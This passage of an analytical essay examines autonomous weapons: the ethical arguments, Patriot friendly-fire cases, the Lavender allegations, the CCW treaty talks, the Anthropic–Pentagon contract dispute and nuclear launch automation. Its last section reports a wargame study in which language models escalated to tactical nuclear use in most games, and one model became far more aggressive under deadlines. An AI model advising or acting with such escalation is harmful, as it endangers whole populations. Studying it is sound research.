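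The first premise may rule out more than its supporters intend. An artillery crew shelling a wood knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it, and few people think this makes the shelling wrong in itself. Asaro's side can answer that an officer at least decided to attack those soldiers at that moment. But an officer also decided to activate the autonomous weapon, so the dispute is then over how specific a human decision has to be. A decision to allow ten minutes of autonomous fire at one trench may be more specific than a decision to shell a whole valley. The argument is most convincing against a weapon that searches a wide area for human targets for days, because the original decision then has little connection with who dies.

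People at risk may also care more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine decides whom to attack. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths, banning them to protect dignity would mean that more civilians die. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that some acts, such as torture, are wrong however many lives they save. They would then have to show that killing someone with an autonomous weapon is more like torture than like killing them with an artillery shell.

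A further objection is that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) quotes the Holy See's representative, who warned in February 2026 that when machines become the combatants, moral judgement and the burden of responsibility disappear, which lowers the threshold for conflict. A government that sends machines also has fewer deaths among its own soldiers to justify to voters. This is also true of cruise missiles and piloted drones, so the argument applies to fighting at a distance in general. Autonomy adds scale, because a force can launch more drones than it has pilots.

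The ICRC (2021) has warned that autonomous weapons might also make wars escalate faster. Suppose one navy's automatic defences shoot down a drone that has strayed off course, and the other navy's system treats this as an attack and fires back. Ships could be sinking before either government learned about the drone. On the other hand, a captain who trusts his automatic defences can wait to see whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, whereas one without them may feel he has to shoot first. Both effects are plausible, and there is too little experience of autonomous forces confronting each other to say which would be larger.

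### The case for

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that robots could behave better than soldiers. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), he pointed out that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It doesn't get angry or want to avenge dead friends. Nor does it tend to fit new information to what it already expects, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done when they shot down an airliner. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect.

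Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack a robot is about to make against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and allows it only if both permit it. He argued that robots might eventually do better than people, without claiming they would be perfect, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

Arkin's survey shows how badly soldiers sometimes behave, but it is not evidence that a machine would do better. A governor that forbids attacks on civilians still depends on a classifier to identify them, and critics doubt the classifier. Besides fear and revenge, orders lead some soldiers to commit war crimes. A robot without anger also has no pity, and it can't testify from conscience afterwards. Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, as many people refused to cheat in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. Arkin's governor would block such orders too, but whoever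 controls the software could rewrite it. His argument is therefore strongest for a government that sincerely wants to obey the law.

Supporters also argue that war may leave no time or radio signal for human approval. Amir Husain, who has written a book on AI and war, told Fortune (2026) that some drones have to operate without human guidance when the enemy jams their signals. An army that insisted on approving each strike could not use those drones. Critics can answer that jamming justifies only limited autonomy. A pilot can choose the target before the signal fails and leave the drone to finish the attack, or an army can restrict drones that lose contact to attacking tanks and radars. Under either limit, the army would miss some chances to attack, particularly against infantry, but the drones would still be useful.

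The humanitarian case for autonomy uses the principle of precautions. If an autonomous weapon reliably harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, the duty to choose the least harmful means might require an army to use it, and a ban would lead to the deaths of people the weapon would have spared. This argument is powerful if such a weapon exists. But a weapon can precisely hit a point that was the wrong one to choose. The missiles at Minab were precision weapons, and according to the officials, the error was in the intelligence behind the strike. An army would need to show that the autonomous weapon improves the choice of targets in conditions like those of the war it is fighting.

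### A ship's gun and a crowded sky

Most critics of autonomous weapons accept some machines that select and attack targets, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a crew that had to approve each burst could easily do so too late. The objections to autonomous weapons are also weak in this case. Those about human dignity and the chance to surrender don't apply, because the target is a missile. It will kill sailors if the gun doesn't fire, and there are usually few civilians nearby. A sailor can also watch the gun and switch it off.

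Even these guns sometimes hit the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the automatic gun on the US frigate *Jarrett* fired at decoys that the battleship *Missouri* had released, and a few rounds hit the *Missouri*. The risk is greater when friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace as the missiles, as they did around the Patriot batteries that destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

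In the Tornado case a person launched the missile, but almost everything the Patriot crew could see supported the machine's mistake. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles covered so many types from around the world that they also fit a jet descending to land. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed without its crew knowing. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded a second set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Patriot crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators concluded the crew had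 followed the rules and fired in what they took to be self-defence.

Combatants were rare in the base-rate example, and hostile missiles were even rarer over Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of over 4,000 to one. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 flights, but an army that looked only at that rate would miss the danger. US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side, as Hawley (2007) calculates in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

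Hawley traces the mistakes to decisions made years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never properly covered this and stressed routine drills over judgement. The Army's inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which makes sense when many friendly aircraft are flying, but during a heavy missile attack the same change could lead to deaths on the ground. The right level of autonomy for a defensive weapon therefore depends on what is in the sky, and a commander may need to change it from one day to the next.

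It is unclear whether armies have since solved the problem. In March 2026 friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait. Early reports differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

### Twenty seconds per target

An officer who approves targets proposed by software is formally in control, and his weapon isn't autonomous. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 alleged that Israeli officers in Gaza had used a system called Lavender this way. According to Utrecht University's summary, the report relied on the testimony of six intelligence officers and said that Lavender had at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the allegation that, early in the war, officers could adopt its lists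 without examining the underlying intelligence. One source called himself and his colleagues a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli army denies this. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports that the army also says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The army's account conflicts less with the accusations than it seems to, because a database can still supply the names and officers can skip checks that the rules require. The army's records could show how long the checks took, but outsiders can't see them. RUSI's *The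 Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

If the officers' account is accurate, their check was nearly useless for identifying combatants. The base-rate example shows why if we assume that all the combatants and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are men. We can then compare checking a target's sex with a real second check that, like the classifier, is right 95 per cent of the time but makes different mistakes.

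| Method | Combatants on the list | Civilians on the list | Share who are combatants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Classifier, then a check that the target is male | 95 | About 248 | 28% |
| Classifier, then a real second check | About 90 | About 25 | 78% |

These numbers are invented, not estimates of Lavender's performance. +972's sources said the army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If the 90 per cent refers to the people it marked, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 were mistakes. If it refers to everyone the system assessed, the share of mistakes on the list could be much higher.

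The sources also alleged that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant. The army says it assesses each strike individually and doesn't attack when it expects excessive civilian harm. Automating proportionality would probably involve a fixed allowance of this kind, which would be easy to program. Every junior militant would then count as equally valuable on every day of the war, but the legal test depends on what the particular attack would achieve at the time.

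Supporters of decision support can fairly argue that Lavender, as +972 describes it, was a misuse of software that might have helped careful analysts. The same argument applies to Maven. But an army that buys such software for its speed will be tempted to save time on the checks. Asaro raised this worry about Iran in Malay Mail's *AI in the battlefield raises chilling questions* (2026), asking how far people were really reviewing the targets they authorised.

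Careful review would have been feasible with enough officers. One officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, by spending 20 seconds on each. Ninety officers could spend half an hour on each name and finish in the same time. Trained analysts are scarce, and some targets move before anyone can study them. But Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in October 2023, so if the allegation is true, the army probably chose to spend 20 seconds on each name when it could have spent longer.

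## Authority: who sets the limits on autonomous weapons

Whoever decides how long an officer must spend on each target also decides how many mistakes the army will accept. If +972's sources are right, the Israeli army made that decision for itself. Governments could instead make it together in a treaty, and AI companies could refuse to supply models for some kinds of attack. In 2026, states argued in Geneva over whether to write such a treaty, while the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought in American courts over what happens when a supplier refuses.

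### The text that states agreed

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) drafted "elements of an instrument", a phrase that leaves open whether the result will be a treaty.

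The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) would forbid the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of autonomous weapons lawful. Judgement here means assessing whether an attack is legal, and control means being able to limit what the weapon does. The amount of each required depends on the context, so a gun that defends a ship at sea may need less supervision than a drone searching a town.

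The draft lists ways to provide this control. States should limit the types of target, the area, the length of the operation and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time or build in a way for it to disable itself, and they should prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. These measures would let an officer foresee roughly what the weapon might hit, though the draft sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks.

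According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American delegates objected in 2025 that the phrase was a new term and not a requirement of existing law. They added that states understood "human control" differently, and that combining it with "judgment" in one standard would leave even more room for interpretation.

The experts' last session was due to end on Friday 4 September 2026. That evening the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets talks run past a deadline without changing the official date. They reached consensus overnight. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. The main differences from the December draft are these:

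| | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| What it protects | Compliance with international law, particularly the law of war | Compliance with the law of war |
| Ethics | People should give it due regard | No mention |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | No mention |
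| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Nothing significant without human intervention | Left for later talks |

The three middle rows come from Human Rights Watch. A week later, In den Bosch described the second slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. France's delegate said at the same meeting that the limits on a weapon changing its own mission were among the points still missing. Human Rights Watch also regrets the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words do not appear in the December draft, so states must have added them in 2026 and then taken them out.

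Losing "context-appropriate" probably matters least, because "appropriate" control could mean almost anything. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece said it accepted the new wording because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The cut to design and development is more serious. The classification faults in the Patriot system used in 2003 had appeared in tests years earlier, and by the time of the attack the crews could do little about them.

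The experts also agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the United States called a major advance. Before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch explained that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers designed it to do. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the description by calling a drone a surveillance tool. He also said that officers determine the group of targets themselves when they pick out a particular enemy formation, but if they name only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as autonomous.

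Turkey joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript of its statement, it does not take "control and human judgment" to set any new legal standard, or to require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is easy to defend, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful control don't require anyone to approve each shot either. But a government that adopted only that point and ignored those conditions could claim control over a weapon that searches a city for days because an officer ordered the search.

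### From a vote to a two-year mandate

On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state can vote on disarmament questions, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records a similar result the previous year, 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions.

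The vote doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate. The decision to open negotiations belonged to the CCW's review conference, which meets every five years and opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted five years to produce a non-binding outcome.

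The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a mandate to work out an instrument over two years. The conference president told reporters that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Treaty supporters got roughly Peru's timetable, but not the commitment to a protocol. A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

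Supporters of a treaty want to act before armies come to depend on these weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups warn that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would stall while deployment goes ahead. They also fear unlawful killings and a loss of accountability. Austria told the preparatory meeting that separate national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more deliberation would not resolve the issues the experts had failed to settle.

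Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate said that international law already covers these weapons, that they can reduce the harm attacks do, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The American delegate was more conciliatory and asked for several years of work on how existing rules apply, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The United States also objects more broadly to global regulation. When it voted against a different resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned that the text might lead to a "global governance" regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

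Russia and the United States are right that the law of war already applies. An army that sends a drone to attack civilians commits a crime with or without a new protocol. But existing law doesn't specify how many hours a commander may let a weapon search or how large an area it may cover, and two governments can disagree about this in good faith. A treaty could narrow that disagreement if it set specific limits. A treaty that only repeated the September text would add little, because most of that text's prohibitions restate existing law.

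Even with a good treaty, compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that waits for human approval attack without it. Supporters of a treaty can answer that most of the law of war works without advance inspection. Nobody can verify that an army won't shoot prisoners, but the prohibition still gives soldiers a reason to refuse such orders and allows courts to convict violators.

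The consensus rule gives the objectors another chance to block agreement in 2028. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties in favour of negotiations, and by September Human Rights Watch put the figure at 70, a majority. Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Supporters of negotiations could probably call one, but adopting a protocol there might still require consensus.

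States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. South Africa, India and South Korea argued in September for keeping the work on autonomous weapons in the CCW, where the major military powers take part. States may have to accept a looser treaty if they want the main producers to join.

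### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Until states agree on binding limits, each military largely sets its own. The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many readers think it does. American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

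The directive does require developers to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere with it. Operators must have training and an interface they can understand. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or request further instructions.

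Some weapons don't need this review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when a commander is most likely to want a weapon nobody has tested properly.

Armed forces have a case for setting these limits themselves because they know the conditions. No diplomat can decide two years ahead how much autonomy a Patriot battery will need on a given day. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without a vote in Congress, and a 2023 law requires it only to tell Congress about changes afterwards. An army also gains from a weapon's speed, while foreign civilians suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. An insurer is in a similar position when its customers pay for most of its errors, though those customers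 can at least sue. Military discretion is easier to accept over the settings of a missile defence system than over whether weapons may seek out and attack people at all.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the military began using its Claude models on classified networks. The company still would not allow Claude to be part of fully autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

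The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions by 27 February. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current AI models are not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help with research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

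Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it passed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created such powers mainly to keep saboteurs and foreign adversaries out of government systems. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause by itself forbids less than Anthropic had wanted to. OpenAI also pointed to technical safeguards, such as supplying the models only through the cloud.

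In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In a federal court in California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures that month because she thought they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. Challenges under the other law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the second designation. It gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses.

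The final rulings split as the earlier ones had. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Both cases concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither could settle who ought to decide how far armies automate killing.

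### Whether a maker may refuse

The argument for the Pentagon starts from democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither voters nor soldiers chose Amodei. If a company's terms limit which attacks an army can make, someone unelected is helping to run the war. A general also has to know that a system will work when he needs it, and he can't know that if the supplier might object halfway through an operation.

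This argument is strong against letting a company supervise operations, but much weaker against a company that states its limits before anyone signs. The Pentagon remained free to build its own model or buy from another company, and OpenAI was ready within hours. A firm that declines a contract doesn't take over the government's defence policy, any more than an engineer who won't work on landmines does. The comparison would fail if only one or two companies could build the model an army needed, because their refusal would then work as a veto and elected governments would have good reason to object.

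Amodei's two restrictions also need different defences. Whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, on which its maker has unusual knowledge. The Pentagon could answer doubts about reliability with test results. Surveillance is mainly a question about what a government may do to its citizens, and a company has no special expertise in that. But the democratic argument is weakest here, because mass surveillance could help a government escape the control of the voters whose authority it invokes.

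A contract that permits "any lawful use" leaves the Pentagon wide discretion over autonomous weapons, because no treaty specifically regulates them and the department itself writes the directive that comes closest to doing so. The Geneva talks therefore affect these contracts. If the United States accepted a binding limit on how long a weapon may search for people, exceeding that limit would be unlawful, and a supplier would have less reason to add its own.

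Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide which weapons their forces use, but that doesn't mean every company must supply them. When a country needs a particular firm's product, its legislature can pass a law to compel production, with conditions and compensation, as the US Congress did with the Defense Production Act in 1950. Calling a company a security risk because it disagreed about contract terms is harder to defend, and it might discourage other suppliers from reporting what their models can't do safely. Still, a company's refusal is poor protection for the people a weapon might kill, because it lasts only until the company changes its policy or the army finds another supplier.

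### Rivals and each other's human control

Governments that distrust treaties still have a selfish reason to care how their rivals' weapons work. If a Chinese drone attacks by mistake, it may well sink an American ship. Rivals could therefore insist on human control of each other's weapons and accept the same requirement for their own in return.

Suppose a navy gains 2 by letting its ships fire automatically, because they react faster, but the resulting accidental attacks harm the rival navy by 3. If both automate, each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. If neither does, each has 0. Both would be better off agreeing not to automate, although each would gain 2 by breaking the agreement, as with the two insurers. The two governments could make this agreement just because each wants to avoid being attacked by accident, even if they share no view about human dignity.

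As with the insurers, neither side can easily tell whether the other is still reviewing anything. But an American captain can see how Chinese drones behave. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on rules for autonomous vehicles modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously near them, and each could check the other's compliance from its own ships. A modern version might require armed drones to stay a certain distance from the other side's ships and turn back when warned.

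Rules of this kind would do more to prevent an accidental war than to protect civilians once a war has begun. An army fighting an insurgency doesn't fear the drones of an equal rival, so it gets little in return for restraint. Major powers facing each other have a much stronger incentive to show restraint, and it grows with the damage one mistaken launch could do. China and the United States had already agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

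## Nuclear weapons: whether the launch decision must stay human

The best-known case for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons comes from an incident in a bunker near Moscow. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers there reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union, and later four more. Soviet strategy called for an immediate counter-attack if the warning system detected incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was responsible for reporting any attack to his superiors. He decided that the warning was false, and no missiles arrived.

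Petrov had several reasons to doubt the computers. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since the Soviet Union could easily retaliate after a small one. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar still showed nothing after several minutes, although this was weaker evidence because the radar couldn't detect missiles beyond the horizon. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits.

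The small number of missiles was like the broken leg in Meehl's example, a relevant fact that the system left out. A programmer could have written a rule to ignore small attacks, but only by anticipating the problem. A machine that launched on the satellites' warning alone would have started a nuclear war that night.

One success is still very weak evidence that people are reliable. If officers wrongly confirmed half of all false alarms, the first one would have an even chance of ending well. To be 95 per cent confident that officers wrongly confirm fewer than one in 20, a researcher would need to see 59 false alarms in a row end well, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. Far fewer serious false alarms are on record. One came in January 1995, when Russia put its nuclear forces on high alert for about eight minutes after scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern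 lights.

The record is also biased, because if an officer had made the wrong choice, there might be nobody left to study it. Earlier that month, on 1 September, people in the Soviet armed forces had made a terrible mistake when they shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

### From false alarms to launches

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whoever checks the alarm. Assume that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a serious false alarm, and that the person or machine in charge wrongly accepts a share *c* of them. If each year is independent of the others:

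Chance of an accidental launch within *n* years = 1 − (1 − 0.1*c*)ⁿ

| Who decides | In one year | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms | 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| A machine that launches on every alarm | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

The 10 per cent rate of false alarms is invented, but the machine's yearly risk is 20 times the person's whatever the rate. With the person deciding, the chance of accidental nuclear war within 50 years is still 22 per cent, which few people would accept if they had a better option.

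A supporter of automation could reply that the machine in this example has no judgement at all. One that rejected 95 per cent of false alarms would match the person, and one that rejected more would be safer. But it is difficult to show that anyone has built such a machine, because there have been no nuclear attacks on a nuclear power for engineers to learn from, whereas Waymo can test its cars over millions of miles. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points to this lack of data and also gives an example of the harm that badly chosen data can do. The Soviet Union had a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it mostly information that fitted their fears, and its biased results contributed to a second nuclear scare in 1983, during a NATO exercise.

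The calculation also counts only one kind of error. An officer who dismissed every alarm would never start a war by accident, but an enemy who knew this might think it safe to attack. Governments therefore also want to be sure of retaliating against a real attack, which makes automation tempting.

### Why a state might automate anyway

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to deter enemies from trying to escape retaliation by killing the leaders who would order it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Perimeter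 therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the final decision to a person.

Such a system could make an accidental war less likely. A leader who knows that the country can retaliate after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so automation would give him more time to decide. But the official in the bunker would have to decide almost alone whether to retaliate, with no orders and only a machine's inference that the country's leaders were dead.

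Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2019 article in which Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States may need its own automated system based on AI, because fast and stealthy new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond.

Automation might also make threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring destruction on the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine does something similar, because the machine won't take the consequences of carrying out the threat into account unless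 somebody programs it to.

However, a machine that is bound to respond to a deliberate challenge may also respond to a false alarm. The state would gain credibility by accepting a higher risk of a war that would destroy it too. The threat also works only if the enemy knows about the machine and believes it is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automated threats are more convincing. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, and then that he had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions humans kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected the missiles or aircraft.

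The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public, then about 1,060 more, and finally 117 Members of Parliament. In the first survey, they stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the other two surveys, which made the automated threat less stark. The table compares the automated threat with the same threat under human control.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first survey | Public, second survey | MPs |
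|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12 percentage points | Up | No clear change |
| Support for defying it | Down | No clear change | Down 9 percentage points |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Up 13 percentage points | Up | No clear change |

The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would then be easier to justify to voters. They also accept that the MPs' answers on credibility make the incentive to automate look somewhat limited, since politicians influence foreign policy more directly than the public does.

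These answers concern an imaginary crisis, and an MP who supports backing down in a survey might not do so under direct pressure from Estonia's government. In the public surveys, explicit nuclear threats of either kind also increased support for military spending, so a state that won one confrontation this way might face a better-armed opponent in the next. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automating launches, but they worry that some government will notice the advantage of doing so.

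### Twenty-one games between AI models

Leaders may also consult AI during a crisis without giving it any power to launch. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, acknowledges that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but expects AI to have a growing role in the advice behind them. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

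Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and chose an actual one, so they could bluff. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne also added accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one.

Computer Weekly reported in its headline on the study that AI chose "nuclear escalation" in 95 per cent of the crises. That phrase covers very different acts, and Payne's results give the 95 per cent figure for two of them. In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, which involved no attack. Also in 95 per cent, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which in the simulation meant limited strikes on military targets. Threats of a strategic strike, against targets such as major cities, occurred in 76 per cent.

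All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a share of the 14 sides it played. The game a model played against itself counts as two sides.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
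|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost to both of the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and become dangerously aggressive in another. This matters particularly for nuclear warnings, which always come with a deadline. However, Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories.

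Threats seldom made the models back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When Claude played itself, each side found the other's threats highly credible, and the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. If people behaved the same way, committing irrevocably to a threat to make the other side back down would be a very poor strategy.

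But the design of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A model that launches under those instructions may be playing the game well. The results also can't show what a model would recommend if it had evidence that the missiles were real.

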